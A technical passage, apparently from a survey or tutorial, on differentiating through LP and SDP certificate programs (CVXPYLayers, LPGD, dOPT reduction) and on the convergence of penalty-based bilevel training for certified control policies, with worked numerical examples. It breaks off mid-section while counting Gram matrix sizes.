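The equations above do not cover the eigenvalue constraint of an SDP. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, handle LPs and SDPs in the same way by converting both to cone programs. Their software, CVXPYLayers, lets an engineer write the problem in ordinary mathematical notation. It then

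1. converts the problem to the standard form of minimising cᵀy subject to Ay + s = h, with s in a convex cone;
2. solves this cone program;
3. differentiates the solution with respect to A, h and c;
4. extracts the original unknowns, such as β, from the solution.

For an LP the cone consists of the vectors with no negative entries, and for an SDP it consists of the matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The conversion in step 1 multiplies the parameters by a fixed sparse matrix, so its adjoint is the transpose of that matrix.

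To keep this conversion linear, the software allows a parameter to multiply an unknown but not another parameter. The barrier conditions satisfy this rule if θ enters the dynamics linearly. The Lyapunov condition P − AᵀPA ⪰ tI does not, because the closed-loop matrix A appears twice in one product. The engineer can rewrite it by adding an unknown matrix W with the constraint W = PA and replacing AᵀPA with AᵀW.

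Step 3 uses the method from *Differentiating Through a Cone Program* (Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues, 2020). At the optimum, the slack vector s and the dual vector z lie in their respective cones and sᵀz = 0. The method stores both in one vector, v = z − s. For an LP, the positive entries of v are multipliers and the negative entries are slacks with their signs reversed. For an SDP, v is a symmetric matrix, and its positive and negative eigenvalues correspond to z and s in the same way. A projection Π recovers z and s as z = Π(v) and s = Π(v) − v. The cone conditions then hold automatically, so only linear equations in y, z and s remain.

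The homogeneous self-dual embedding adds a scalar w to these unknowns and combines all the equations into one residual, which is zero at a solution. If w is positive, the solver can divide by it to recover an optimal solution. Differentiating the residual gives a linear system Md = −r, where r is the change in the residual caused by the change in the data and d is the resulting change in (y, v, w). This requires Π to be differentiable, which it is when no entry of v (or, for an SDP, no eigenvalue) is zero. The farmer's problem at a levy of 1 violates this condition because the multiplier and the slack are both zero.

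Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues solve the system with LSQR, an iterative method that multiplies vectors by M and Mᵀ without storing M. In one example they differentiated the optimal value of an SDP with respect to 4,515,000 numbers, which required solving a system of 90,401 equations. Storing M as a dense matrix would have taken about 65 gigabytes. The envelope rule gives the derivative of the optimal value without solving a linear system.

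Their theorem assumes that M is invertible, but M is never invertible at a solution. Multiplying (y, v, w) by a positive number leaves the residual at zero, so M maps that direction to zero. This is harmless in practice because the recovered solution does not change in that direction, and LSQR's least-squares answer still gives the right derivative. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2021) fixes w = 1, which removes the direction and makes invertibility a meaningful condition. When the derivative does not exist, CVXPYLayers returns a least-squares answer as a heuristic, so the training algorithm may receive a number unrelated to how the certificate changes.

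### Corners and jumps in linear programs

If an LP has a unique solution, the solution is a corner of the feasible region. In the simplest case, a corner satisfies exactly as many constraints with equality as there are unknowns. Let A_J y = h_J be these active constraints. As long as the same constraints stay active, the corner moves according to

dy = A_J⁻¹(dh_J − dA_J y).

The objective does not appear in this formula. If θ affects only the objective, the solution stays at the same corner until another becomes better, then jumps to that corner.

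Suppose, for instance, that a verifier certifies a rectangle with half-widths r₁ and r₂, and that the safety conditions reduce to r₁ ≤ 2, r₂ ≤ 2 and r₁ + r₂ ≤ 3. The verifier maximises θr₁ + (1 − θ)r₂. For θ between 0.5 and 1 the solution is (2, 1), and for θ between 0 and 0.5 it is (1, 2). At θ = 0.5, every point on the segment between these corners is optimal. Let the learner's loss be (2 − r₂)², which favours a large r₂. At θ = 0.6 the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is zero, so gradient descent leaves θ unchanged, even though lowering it below 0.5 would reduce the loss to zero.

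When θ affects the constraints, the corner can move smoothly. For the scalar system with λ = −1 and |x| ≤ 3, suppose the verifier finds the smallest b for which x² − b is a barrier function, since this gives the tightest bound on how far the state can travel. The rate-of-change condition requires b ≥ 27 − 18θ, and the initial set requires b ≥ 1. At θ = 1.4 the solution is b = 1.8, and it falls at a rate of 18 per unit of θ. From θ = 13/9 onwards, the initial-set constraint determines the solution, and b stays at 1.

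The slack program from the previous section gives a much less useful solution gradient. With λ = 0, the optimal quadratic is (x² − 1)/3 for every θ below 1, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero. For θ above 1, every β₂ of at least 1/3 is optimal, so there is no single certificate to differentiate. To use the certificate in a loss, the engineer must add an objective to the verifier that selects one certificate, such as the one with the smallest b.

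Jumps can also make training cycle. Bolte, Le and colleagues constructed an outer problem that minimises (x − s₁)² + 4(y − s₂)², where the inner problem sets s to (3, 5) if −3x + y + 2 is positive and to (0, 0) if it is negative. The expression equals 2 at (0, 0), so gradient descent moves (x, y) towards (3, 5), where the expression equals −2 and gradient descent moves (x, y) back towards (0, 0). Gradient descent with CVXPYLayers settled into a cycle of points that were not locally optimal, and small changes to the problem did not stop the cycling.

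### Smoothing, perturbation and LPGD

One repair adds a small quadratic term to the verifier's objective. In the rectangle example, subtracting (μ/2)(r₁² + r₂²), with μ below 1/3, gives

r₂ = 1.5 − (2θ − 1)/(2μ) when |2θ − 1| ≤ μ.

With μ = 0.3, the solution at θ = 0.6 has r₂ = 1.17 and a slope of −3.3, so the learner lowers θ. The certificate remains valid because the constraints have not changed, although it is no longer optimal for the original objective. With μ = 0.1, the solution changes only for θ between 0.45 and 0.55, so the gradient at 0.6 is still zero. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) describes this weakness in general, noting that smoothing removes the jump but leaves the derivative near zero across large regions. The paper proposes training on a surrogate loss, even when the solver is differentiable. Its surrogates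 are meant for learning to predict an LP's objective coefficients from examples where the true coefficients are known, and a certificate search normally has no such examples.

Random perturbation replaces the solution with its average over noisy versions of the problem. Adding uniform noise of up to 0.2 in either direction to θ = 0.6 puts a quarter of the draws below 0.5. The average r₂ is therefore 1.25, and its slope is −2.5. Each update requires many solves, because an estimate from only a few is noisy.

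*LPGD* (Paulus, Martius and Musil, 2024) uses the loss to choose the perturbation. The method, Lagrangian proximal gradient descent, solves the program and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the solution. It then adds τ times this gradient to the cost vector and solves again. The difference between the two solutions, divided by τ, replaces the missing derivative with respect to the cost vector.

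In the rectangle example at θ = 0.6, the loss has a derivative of −2 with respect to r₂. With τ = 0.2, the second solve maximises 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ and returns (1, 2). The replacement gradient with respect to θ is 10, so the learner lowers θ. With τ = 0.05, the second objective is 0.6r₁ + 0.5r₂, the solution stays at (2, 1), and the gradient is zero. With a larger τ, the method finds improvements further away but approximates the original loss less closely.

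The method also works when θ multiplies the certificate's coefficients. If L is the Lagrangian, the general formula is

(1/τ)[∂L/∂θ at the second solution − ∂L/∂θ at the first solution],

where both solutions include their multipliers. Each term is an envelope-rule gradient, so the learner needs one extra solve and no KKT system. Where the true solution gradient exists, the formula approaches it as τ goes to zero.

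### Curvature and the dOPT reduction

The solution of an SDP can move smoothly even when θ affects only the objective, because the feasible region can have a curved boundary. Vandenberghe and Boyd's example had the region t ≥ √(1 + x²), which is the set where the matrix

Z with rows (t − x, −1) and (−1, t + x)

has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising t − θx over this region gives x = θ/√(1 − θ²). At θ = 0.6 the solution is x = 0.75 and t = 1.25, and x rises at a rate of 1.953 per unit of θ.

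The reduction that Yang and colleagues call dOPT replaces the SDP near its solution with a quadratic program that has only equality constraints and the same first derivative. Given the optimal matrix Z and the optimal dual matrix S from any solver, it works as follows:

1. Find the eigenvectors of Z with eigenvalue zero, and place them in the columns of a matrix U.
2. Require the change dZ to satisfy UᵀdZ U = 0, along with the program's own equations.
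3. Add the quadratic term ⟨S, dZ Z⁺ dZ⟩ to the objective, where Z⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of Z and leaves the zero ones at zero.
4. Differentiate the KKT conditions of this program.

The resulting linear system is symmetric, so the adjoint solve for backpropagation uses the same matrix.

In the example, Z has the zero eigenvector (2, 1)/√5, and the condition on dZ becomes dt = 0.6 dx, the tangent to the curve t = √(1 + x²) at the solution. The tangent alone does not determine dx, because at θ = 0.6 the objective t − θx is constant along it. The dual matrix is S = UUᵀ and the other eigenvalue of Z is 2.5, so the quadratic term is 0.256 dx². If θ rises by dθ, the reduced program minimises −dθ dx + 0.256 dx². The solution is dx = dθ/0.512 = 1.953 dθ, which agrees with the exact formula.

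The case with several zero eigenvalues appears to be harder. Yang and colleagues use the example Z = diag(0, 0, 1). Raising either of the first two diagonal entries by ε gives eigenvalues 0, ε and 1, but the direction perpendicular to the cone's boundary differs between the two cases, however small ε is, so no single smooth equation describes the boundary near Z. The reduction avoids this problem because the condition UᵀdZ U = 0 excludes both changes but still permits changes to the last row and column, where the curvature is well defined.

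The two-mode system from the previous section has this structure. At its optimum, P = diag(1/3, 2/3), and the matrix P − AᵀPA − tI is zero, so both of its eigenvalues are zero. The reduction keeps the whole matrix at zero. For a change da₁ in the first growth factor, with p the top-left entry of P, the diagonal entries give

0.5 dp − dt = 0.471 da₁ and −0.25 dp − dt = 0.

The solution is dp = 0.63 da₁ and dt = −0.157 da₁, which matches the earlier results. The equations determine it without the curvature term.

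Yang and colleagues make three main assumptions about the solution. Strict complementarity means that every active constraint has a nonzero multiplier. For an SDP, Z + S must have no zero eigenvalue. Nondegeneracy means that the active constraints are independent of one another, which makes the multipliers unique. Second-order sufficiency requires the objective, including the curvature term, to rise in every direction that the active constraints leave open, so that no other solution lies nearby. (They also require the cone to have a suitably smooth local description, which the LP and SDP cones do.)

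A solution with many zero eigenvalues can be differentiated under these conditions, but if the SDP is a relaxation, that solution may not solve the original problem. *SDPRLayers* (2024) differentiates polynomial optimisation problems in robotics through their SDP relaxations. Its theory covers only exact relaxations, where the solution matrix has rank one and therefore only one nonzero eigenvalue. For other relaxations, the paper suggests differentiating the relaxation's own KKT conditions, which has weaker theoretical support.

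A solver also returns small numbers in place of exact zeros, so software has to decide which constraints are active. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) shows that an approximate solution may not contain enough information to decide this. In its example, y minimises ½(y − 100)² subject to y ≤ 100x. The constraint binds when x is below 1, so y has a slope of 100 there, but when x is above 1, y stays at 100 and its slope is zero. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ can return y = 100 and a zero multiplier at two values of x that are 10⁻⁸ apart, one on each side of 1. No continuous formula based on x and the solver's output can give an accurate gradient at both values. To get around this, the paper shifts each constraint by a small random amount and estimates the gradient of the resulting average, which is smooth.

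### When the assumptions fail

Certificate programs can easily violate these assumptions. A policy that passes verification with a margin usually has many certificates, and even a unique barrier function can have many Gram matrices. Strict complementarity fails whenever training moves the policy exactly to a point where a constraint becomes active or inactive.

Existing theory deals well with kinks, the points where a function has no ordinary derivative. Bolte, Le and colleagues prove an implicit function theorem for functions with kinks by replacing the Jacobian with a conservative Jacobian, a set of matrices that still satisfies the chain rule at almost every point along any smooth path. When an equation F(x, y) = 0 defines y, each matrix in the set has a block A for x and a block B for y. If every such B is invertible, −B⁻¹A can be used as a derivative of y.

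For the farmer with a ration of 3, the optimal choice satisfies y − min(4 − x, 3) = 0. At a levy of 1, A can be any number from 0 to 1 and B is always 1, so the theorem gives every slope from −1 to 0. Software can return any of these slopes and still follow a consistent theory. Bolte, Le and colleagues extend the result to cone programs, but they require a unique solution and invertible matrices. Their extension therefore covers a certificate that changes direction suddenly, as b does at θ = 13/9, but not one that jumps or has a continuum of alternatives.

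A later result removes the uniqueness requirement, but only for the optimal value. *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness* (Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré, 2026) shows that the envelope formula, evaluated at any optimal solution with any matching multipliers, gives a conservative gradient, which equals the true gradient at almost every θ. The result assumes that the problem's functions belong to a broad class that includes polynomials, that the optimal solutions stay bounded, and that a constraint qualification similar to Slater's condition holds.

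The formula can still be wrong at isolated points. In their example, the program minimises x₁x₂ subject to x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ + θ ≤ 0 and x₂ − θ ≤ 0. The optimal value is zero for every θ, so its derivative is zero. But at θ = 0 a solver may return x = (−1, 0) with a multiplier of 1 on the constraint x₂ + θ ≤ 0, and the formula gives a derivative of 1.

This difference between the two results is a strong reason to rewrite the loss as an optimal value where possible. If the aim is a large certified region, for example, the verifier can maximise the region's size subject to the certificate conditions. The learner then needs no solution gradient, and having several equally large regions causes difficulty only at isolated policies. A loss that depends on how a run-time filter behaves is harder to rewrite this way.

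### Unrolling and finite differences

Unrolling differentiates the solver's steps instead of the conditions for an optimum. In the fertiliser example without a ration, a simple solver could repeat y ← y + 0.1(4 − x − y). Differentiating each step with respect to x gives D ← 0.9D − 0.1, where D approximates dy/dx. If D starts at zero, it reaches −0.65 after 10 steps and −0.995 after 50; the exact value is −1. Stopping the solver early therefore affects both the solution and its derivative.

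*Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth iterative algorithms* (2022) justifies unrolling for solvers whose steps have kinks, provided that each step is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the difference between any two points by at least a fixed factor. The step above multiplies these differences by 0.9. A gradient step on an LP is not a contraction, because it moves every point inside the feasible region by the same amount and so brings no two closer together. Unrolling also requires access to the solver's code, as Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré point out, so it cannot be used with closed-source solvers.

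Finite differences work with any solver. The engineer solves the program at θ + h and θ − h and divides the change in the certificate by 2h. This takes two solves for each policy parameter, and a small h magnifies solver errors. If b is accurate to 10⁻⁶ and h is 10⁻⁴, the estimated slope can be wrong by 0.01. A large h acts as smoothing. In the rectangle example at θ = 0.6, h = 0.05 gives a slope of zero for r₂, while h = 0.2 spans the jump and gives −2.5.

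LPGD is also a finite-difference method, but it shifts the cost vector in a single direction set by the loss, so the number of solves does not grow with the number of policy parameters. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* computes finite differences on a simpler program, in which the active constraints become linear equations. For a policy with few parameters, ordinary finite differences are still a useful check on the other methods, as long as the engineer tries several values of h and confirms that the same constraints are active in every solve.

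## Updating the policy: what convergence is and is not guaranteed

The training loop computes the gradients J_θ and c*_θ of the return J and the slack c*, changes the policy parameters by l(J_θ − 2ρc*c*_θ), where l is the step length and ρ the penalty weight, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the penalised objective is zero, if ρ stays fixed and the step lengths are suitable. They also prove that the policy approaches the best one that has a certificate if every update finds the exact global maximum and ρ grows without limit. Few training runs satisfy the assumptions of either result.

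### A stationary point for a fixed penalty

Let F(θ) = ρc*(θ)² − J(θ) be the quantity to minimise. The proof assumes that its gradient F_θ is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in θ. It also assumes that each step length satisfies the Wolfe conditions. For constants 0 < d₁ < d₂ < 1, these require that

- the step lowers F by at least d₁l‖F_θ‖²;
- at the end of the step, F slopes downward at most d₂ times as steeply as at the start.

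The slope condition rules out very short steps. It requires the slope to flatten over the step, and the Lipschitz assumption limits how fast that can happen, so l ≥ (1 − d₂)/L. Each step therefore lowers F by at least (d₁(1 − d₂)/L)‖F_θ‖². If the return is bounded, the total decrease in F is finite, so the gradient must tend to zero.

The published training loop differs slightly from the one in the proof. It raises ρ on every pass, so F changes between steps and the decreases can no longer be summed. It also takes l as an input instead of searching for it, and it estimates the return from one trajectory, which it cuts short if the state enters the shielding set. A small change in θ can trigger this early stop and make the recorded return jump. To apply the result, an engineer would have to hold ρ fixed until the gradient is small and solve the certificate program again for every trial step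 length.

An LP or SDP verifier can also break the Lipschitz assumption, because its optimal value has kinks. Squaring the slack smooths the kink at c* = 0, because the gradient of c*² contains the factor c* and so goes continuously to zero there, but it does not smooth kinks where the slack is positive. In the earlier scalar example that relaxed every barrier condition, with ε = 1, the slope of c* in θ jumps from −0.08 to −0.06 at θ = 0.5, where c* is 0.1. The slope of c*² therefore jumps from −0.016 to −0.012, so no finite L satisfies the assumption.

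Asl and Overton (2017) show in *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* that gradient descent can stall on a function with a kink even when every step satisfies the Wolfe conditions. In two variables, their example is f(x) = a|x₁| + x₂, a steep valley whose floor slopes gently downward without end. Along a gradient step, the slope changes only where the step crosses x₁ = 0, so the slope condition forces every step to cross the valley floor. If a is large, the decrease condition allows only a short overshoot. With a = 4, d₁ = 0.1 and a start at x₁ = 1, any number of steps lowers x₂ by at most 5.7 in total. A steep unsquared slack penalty combined with a gentle return gradient can produce this kind of valley.

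Step lengths chosen in advance avoid this failure. In *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions* (2018), Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues consider lengths such as 1/k at step k, whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. They prove that if the iterates stay bounded, every limit point is stationary in Clarke's sense (his generalised gradient contains zero there). The function must be locally Lipschitz and semialgebraic, meaning that finitely many polynomial inequalities describe its graph.

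Certified training can meet these conditions. If the dynamics, policy and reward are polynomials, the return over a fixed number of time steps is a polynomial in θ, and minimising over the certificate's coefficients keeps the slack semialgebraic. The theorem also allows random errors that average to zero, such as those from sampling trajectories. However, Clarke stationarity is a weak property, since even a maximum can be Clarke stationary, as x = 0 is for the function −|x|.

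*On convergence rates of subgradient descent on semialgebraic functions* (Chzhen and Schechtman, 2026) gives the first convergence rates for functions of this kind, which are smooth on each of finitely many pieces. If the pieces have R + 1 different dimensions, the average squared gradient along nearby pieces falls at least as fast as K^(−2/(3R+8)) over K steps. A one-parameter policy with a single kink has R = 1, because the kink has dimension 0 and the intervals beside it have dimension 1. Halving the bound then takes about 45 times as many steps, compared with about 520,000 times as many for a policy with ten parameters and pieces of every dimension. These are worst-case figures, and they hold only if the policy stays in a bounded region specified beforehand.

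The rates also apply to the conservative gradients that Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré obtained from the envelope formula, so they still hold when the formula gives a wrong slope at an isolated kink. The conclusion is weaker, however, because training may settle at a point where the formula can return zero although the true slope is not zero.

### A global solution in the limit

For the second result, let θ̄ be the best policy with a certificate, so that c*(θ̄) = 0. If θₖ maximises the penalised objective with weight ρₖ, it does at least as well as θ̄:

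J(θₖ) − ρₖc*(θₖ)² ≥ J(θ̄), and therefore c*(θₖ)² ≤ (J(θₖ) − J(θ̄))/ρₖ.

When returns are bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero as ρₖ grows. Any limit of the policies θₖ then has zero slack and a return no lower than J(θ̄).

The argument requires J and c* to be continuous and the policy family to contain at least one policy that the verifier can certify. Continuity is usually easy to arrange with a slack. Exact global maximisation, which the argument also assumes, is harder because the objective is generally not concave in θ and a gradient method may stop at a local maximum. The theorem concerns only the limit and does not guarantee zero slack at any finite ρ. The earlier example with J = −θ showed that a squared penalty can leave some slack however large ρ is.

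### Why the slack stays positive

Suppose that a policy has one feedback gain k, that its return is −k² because strong feedback uses energy, and that its violation is c = max(0, 1.5 − k). The best safe policy is k = 1.5, with a return of −2.25. With a squared penalty, the learner maximises −k² − ρc², and the optimum is

k = 1.5ρ/(1 + ρ), where c = 1.5/(1 + ρ).

The violation is 0.136 at ρ = 10 and 0.0015 at ρ = 1000, and it is positive for every finite ρ. At the safety boundary, k = 1.5, lowering k raises the return at a rate of 3, whereas the slope of the penalty ρc² is zero. A small enough step into the unsafe region therefore always raises the return by more than it raises the penalty.

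With an unsquared penalty ρc, the optimum is k = ρ/2 for ρ below 3 and exactly k = 1.5 for any ρ ≥ 3. Such a penalty is exact, and the threshold of 3 is the multiplier of the safety constraint at the optimum. Zheng, Li and Li (2026) prove a similar property in *Exact-Penalty Prox-Linear Methods for Bilevel Optimization with ℓ₁ Lower-Level Gradient Penalty*. Their penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the inner objective's partial derivatives, and it is exact for a large enough weight under their regularity assumptions. The penalised objective has kinks, so they use a prox-linear method instead of plain gradient steps.

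This affects the rule that stops training when c* = 0. With the squared penalty, ρ = 10 and l = 0.01, each update replaces k by 0.78k + 0.3. Starting from 0, k rises towards 1.364 and the rule never takes effect. If ρ keeps rising while l stays at 0.01, the updates become unstable once ρ passes 99. As in the earlier example, an overshoot then soon carries k past 1.5 and ends training.

A more careful optimiser follows the exact maximum, but at ρ = 10⁷ the violation is only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A solver accurate to 10⁻⁶ cannot distinguish this from zero, so the loop stops and reports a certificate for a policy that does not have one.

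The stopping rule works better with the exact penalty. With ρ = 4 and l = 0.01, the gain climbs steadily, crosses the boundary at 1.5 and stops within about 0.01 of it. If training continued, the gain would keep crossing back and forth, and only about one iterate in four would pass. With the squared penalty, a target margin of 0.1 gives a safe optimum for every ρ ≥ 15. With either penalty, the loop should stop only when the margin exceeds the solver's error, not when the computed slack is zero.

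Even a very large penalty does not help if the slack itself has a local minimum above zero. An example is the scalar system dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −κ(θ)x, where κ(θ) = (θ³ − 3θ)/4 is nonlinear in θ, as a neural network policy is in its parameters. With B = x² − 2 and λ = 0, the slack is 2(1 − κ) for κ below 1. At θ = −1 it equals 1, and moving θ slightly in either direction increases it. Gradient descent from θ = −1.5 therefore ends at −1, although every θ above about 2.2 is safe. Raising ρ only makes the local minimum steeper. If the certificate's degree is too low or λ is unsuitable, the slack can also be positive for every policy in the family, and so at every stationary point.

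### Conflict between return and certificate

Wang and colleagues list the interaction between the return and slack gradients as one reason their method may fail to find a certified policy. Suppose a policy has two parameters, the return has gradient (3, 4), and the slack has gradient (1, 0). The change that raises the return fastest also raises the slack. With ρ = 10, the training loop moves θ in the direction (3 − 20c*, 4), which increases the slack whenever c* is below 0.15.

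Projection removes the part of the return gradient that raises the slack. In the example it leaves (0, 4), which still improves the return and does not change the slack to first order. The engineer then adds a term that lowers the slack. If this term is proportional to c*, the slack shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so this method also needs a target margin. Projection cannot help a policy with one parameter, such as the gain k, because the whole return gradient points towards the boundary.

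Multiplier updates instead adjust the weight of a linear penalty on violations during training. Let v = 1.5 − k, which is negative for a policy with a margin, and let the learner maximise −k² − ηv − ρv². After each maximisation, the update adds 2ρv to the multiplier η and sets η to zero if the result is negative. Starting from η = 0 with ρ = 10, the violation is 0.136 after the first round, 0.012 after the second and 0.001 after the third. The multiplier approaches 3, the threshold of the exact penalty. A squared penalty alone would need ρ above 1000 to reach the same accuracy, and such a large weight requires very short gradient steps.

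Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) use a simpler update, without the squared term, in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*. They keep the multiplier within a fixed interval, which they justify by assuming that some policy always satisfies the constraint with a minimum margin. In the gain example, the policy k = 2.5 has a margin of 1 and a return 4 below the best safe one. Dividing the return gap by the margin gives 4, an upper bound on the true multiplier of 3. This bound relies on a concave return and a linear constraint, and a certified policy search generally has neither. It also needs a signed margin. The slack c* is never negative, so if the constraint is c* ≤ 0, no policy can satisfy it with a positive margin.

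Engineers can also avoid the conflict by first training only on the slack or margin until the policy passes, then improving the return while rejecting any update that loses the certificate. If the second stage starts at k = 2 with l = 0.1, the first update gives k = 1.6. A full second step would give 1.28 and a half step 1.44, both of which fail the check. A quarter step gives 1.52, which passes, with a return of −2.31, close to the best possible −2.25.

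Every policy accepted in the second stage has a certificate, so training can stop at any time. However, each rejected update requires another solve. With several parameters, the policy may also get stuck at the boundary of the certified region if the return gradient points across it. Projecting the gradient onto the boundary lets the policy move along it. The result also depends on which certified policy the first stage finds, because there may be separate certified regions that small updates cannot cross between.

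### What bilevel theory offers

Most convergence theory for bilevel optimisation assumes that the inner objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as fast as (μ/2)‖y‖² for some μ > 0. *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) calls this assumption conventional. Strong convexity makes the inner solution y unique and, without constraints, differentiable in the outer variables. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) also allows the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the gap between the objective and its minimum. Its method reaches an outer gradient of size ε in about ε⁻² gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches gradient descent on an ordinary nonconvex problem.

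Inequality constraints make the outer objective nonsmooth and increase the computation required. *First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Kornowski, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) obtains the ε⁻² rate for linear equalities. For linear inequalities it proves only convergence to Goldstein stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients within a distance δ to be no larger than ε. This weaker condition is used because the gradient itself may not become small near the optimum. In the gain example with penalty 4c, the slope is about 1 just below k = 1.5 and about −3 just above it, but a weighted average of the two is zero. With δ = 0.02, k = 1.49 therefore counts as stationary even though it is unsafe.

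Reaching such a point takes about dδ⁻¹ε⁻³ evaluations for an outer problem with d variables. If the algorithm has the exact dual variables, the number of evaluations becomes δ⁻¹ε⁻⁴. With d = 1000, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10⁸ and 10⁶ before constants. A verifier nearly meets the requirement for exact dual variables because its solver returns them to high accuracy.

It does not meet the other assumptions. An LP or SDP has a linear objective, with zero curvature. Kornowski and colleagues also require the rows of the inner constraint matrix to be linearly independent, but the small slack program for the scalar system has four inequalities in only three unknowns. Their outer variables also shift the right-hand side of the constraints, whereas policy parameters usually multiply the certificate's coefficients. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) studies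 uniform convexity as a middle case, which permits flatter functions such as y⁴ but excludes linear ones.

Value-function methods avoid differentiating the inner solution. They replace the requirement that y solve the inner problem with two conditions: y is feasible, and its inner objective is at most the optimal value v(x) (*Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers*, 2026). No feasible y has an inner objective below v(x), so Slater's condition fails, and the multiplier of the second condition may be unbounded.

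Penalising the gap between the inner objective and v(x) is one way around this. *A Single-Loop First-Order Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds this gap, divided by a small number δ, to the outer objective. Its algorithm updates all the variables together and needs on the order of ε⁻³ iterations. The penalised objective differs from the true one by at most δℓ²/(2μ), where ℓ bounds how fast the outer objective changes. This bound is infinite for an LP, where μ is zero, but the quadratic smoothing term described earlier would make μ positive.

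Other methods weaken the conditions on the constraints. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) allows general convex constraints instead of linear ones. *An Augmented Lagrangian Value Function Method for Lower-level Constrained Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2025) uses convexity and Slater's condition, both of which a slack program normally satisfies, to prove that its smoothed value function keeps the same optimal solutions.

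If the inner problem is not strongly convex, the outer problem can be much worse behaved. Chen and colleagues discuss an example in which the inner problem minimises xy over 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and the outer loss is x² + y². For fixed x, the inner problem is a linear program whose solution is y = 1 when x is negative and y = 0 when x is positive. Gradient descent from a negative x moves towards zero, where the gradient vanishes and the loss approaches 1, even though any small positive x would have a loss near zero. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) proves that bilevel optimisation is harder than ordinary or min-max optimisation even when the inner problem is strongly convex.

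These difficulties matter much less when the loss uses only the slack. In the example, the inner problem's optimal value is min(x, 0), which is continuous even though the solution jumps. Both levels of Wang and colleagues' problem penalise slack, so minimising ρc*² − J over θ is equivalent to the single-level problem of minimising ρc² − J over θ, β and c together, subject to the relaxed certificate conditions. This single-level problem is still nonconvex because θ multiplies β. The results about jumping inner solutions do not apply to it, but they do apply to a loss that depends on the certificate itself, such as the energy use of a run-time filter.

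Chen and colleagues also prove a hardness result for methods that solve the inner problem with gradient steps. Their inner objective is a strictly convex quadratic whose variables form a chain, and each gradient evaluation can pass information only one link further. The outer loss depends only on the far half of the chain. Methods that take too few inner steps compute an outer gradient of zero and stay at their starting point, even though the true outer gradient there is 1. A single linear solve would find the inner minimum. The result therefore does not limit a verifier that solves its program to optimality, but it is a reason not to replace the solver with a few gradient steps.

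### Results from bilevel reinforcement learning

In recent work on bilevel reinforcement learning, the inner problem usually trains a policy and the outer problem adjusts the reward or the constraints. In certified control, the outer problem trains the policy and the inner problem is a convex program, so the published convergence rates do not directly apply.

Saxena and Aggarwal study an inner problem with a constraint on expected cost. Several policies may be optimal, and the optimal policy may change abruptly with the outer variables, so they define the outer loss using the policy their inner algorithm returns. To differentiate this loss, they replace each reward and cost signal with a random one that has the same mean. For example, a reward of 0.5 with a bound of 1 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The outer variables then affect only the probabilities, and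 a standard identity gives an unbiased gradient estimate without differentiating through the inner training.

Reaching accuracy ε at both levels takes about ε⁻⁸ samples in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 256. This construction is unnecessary with a verifier, because the verifier solves a deterministic program and returns the derivative of its optimal value. The constraint guarantee does not carry over to the verifier setting, because it bounds only the expected violation.

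Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) need about ε⁻² samples to bring the expected squared outer gradient down to order ε, compared with ε⁻³ in their earlier work. Many analyses assume that policy learning satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which would make every stationary policy optimal. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* gives a counterexample, a smooth policy family with a stationary point that is not optimal. In certified training, the return part of the objective can therefore leave the learner stuck at a suboptimal policy even if the verifier's slack causes no trouble. Gaur and colleagues restore this condition near the starting policy by penalising departures from a reference policy, but the penalty changes the objective, and the guarantee is local.

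*DiffOP* by Bian, Feng and Shi (2024) is closer to certified control. Its policy chooses actions by solving a planning problem with learnable costs and dynamics, and the training algorithm differentiates that solution. The squared gradient reaches order ε in about 1/ε iterations, each using a number of sample trajectories that grows roughly as ε⁻². The proof assumes bounds on the first and second derivatives of the solution, and Bian and colleagues establish these bounds for unconstrained, strongly convex planning problems. A certificate that jumps between corners of an LP violates this assumption. A loss that uses only the slack needs such bounds for c* alone, and they can hold in a region of policies where the slack has no kinks.

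## What each training step costs, and how accurate the gradient is

Each policy update requires solving the certificate program at least once, and usually a further calculation for the derivative. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of updates. If one solve takes ten seconds, the solves for ten thousand updates take more than a day.

### How certificate programs grow

The Gram matrix for a polynomial of degree 2r in n variables has one row for each monomial of degree at most r. To count these monomials, write r marks and n dividers in a row. The marks before the first divider give the exponent of x₁, the marks between the first and second dividers give the exponent of x₂, and so on. Marks after the last divider go unused. Each arrangement gives a different monomial, so the side of the matrix is

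C(n + r, r) = (n + r)!/(n! r!).

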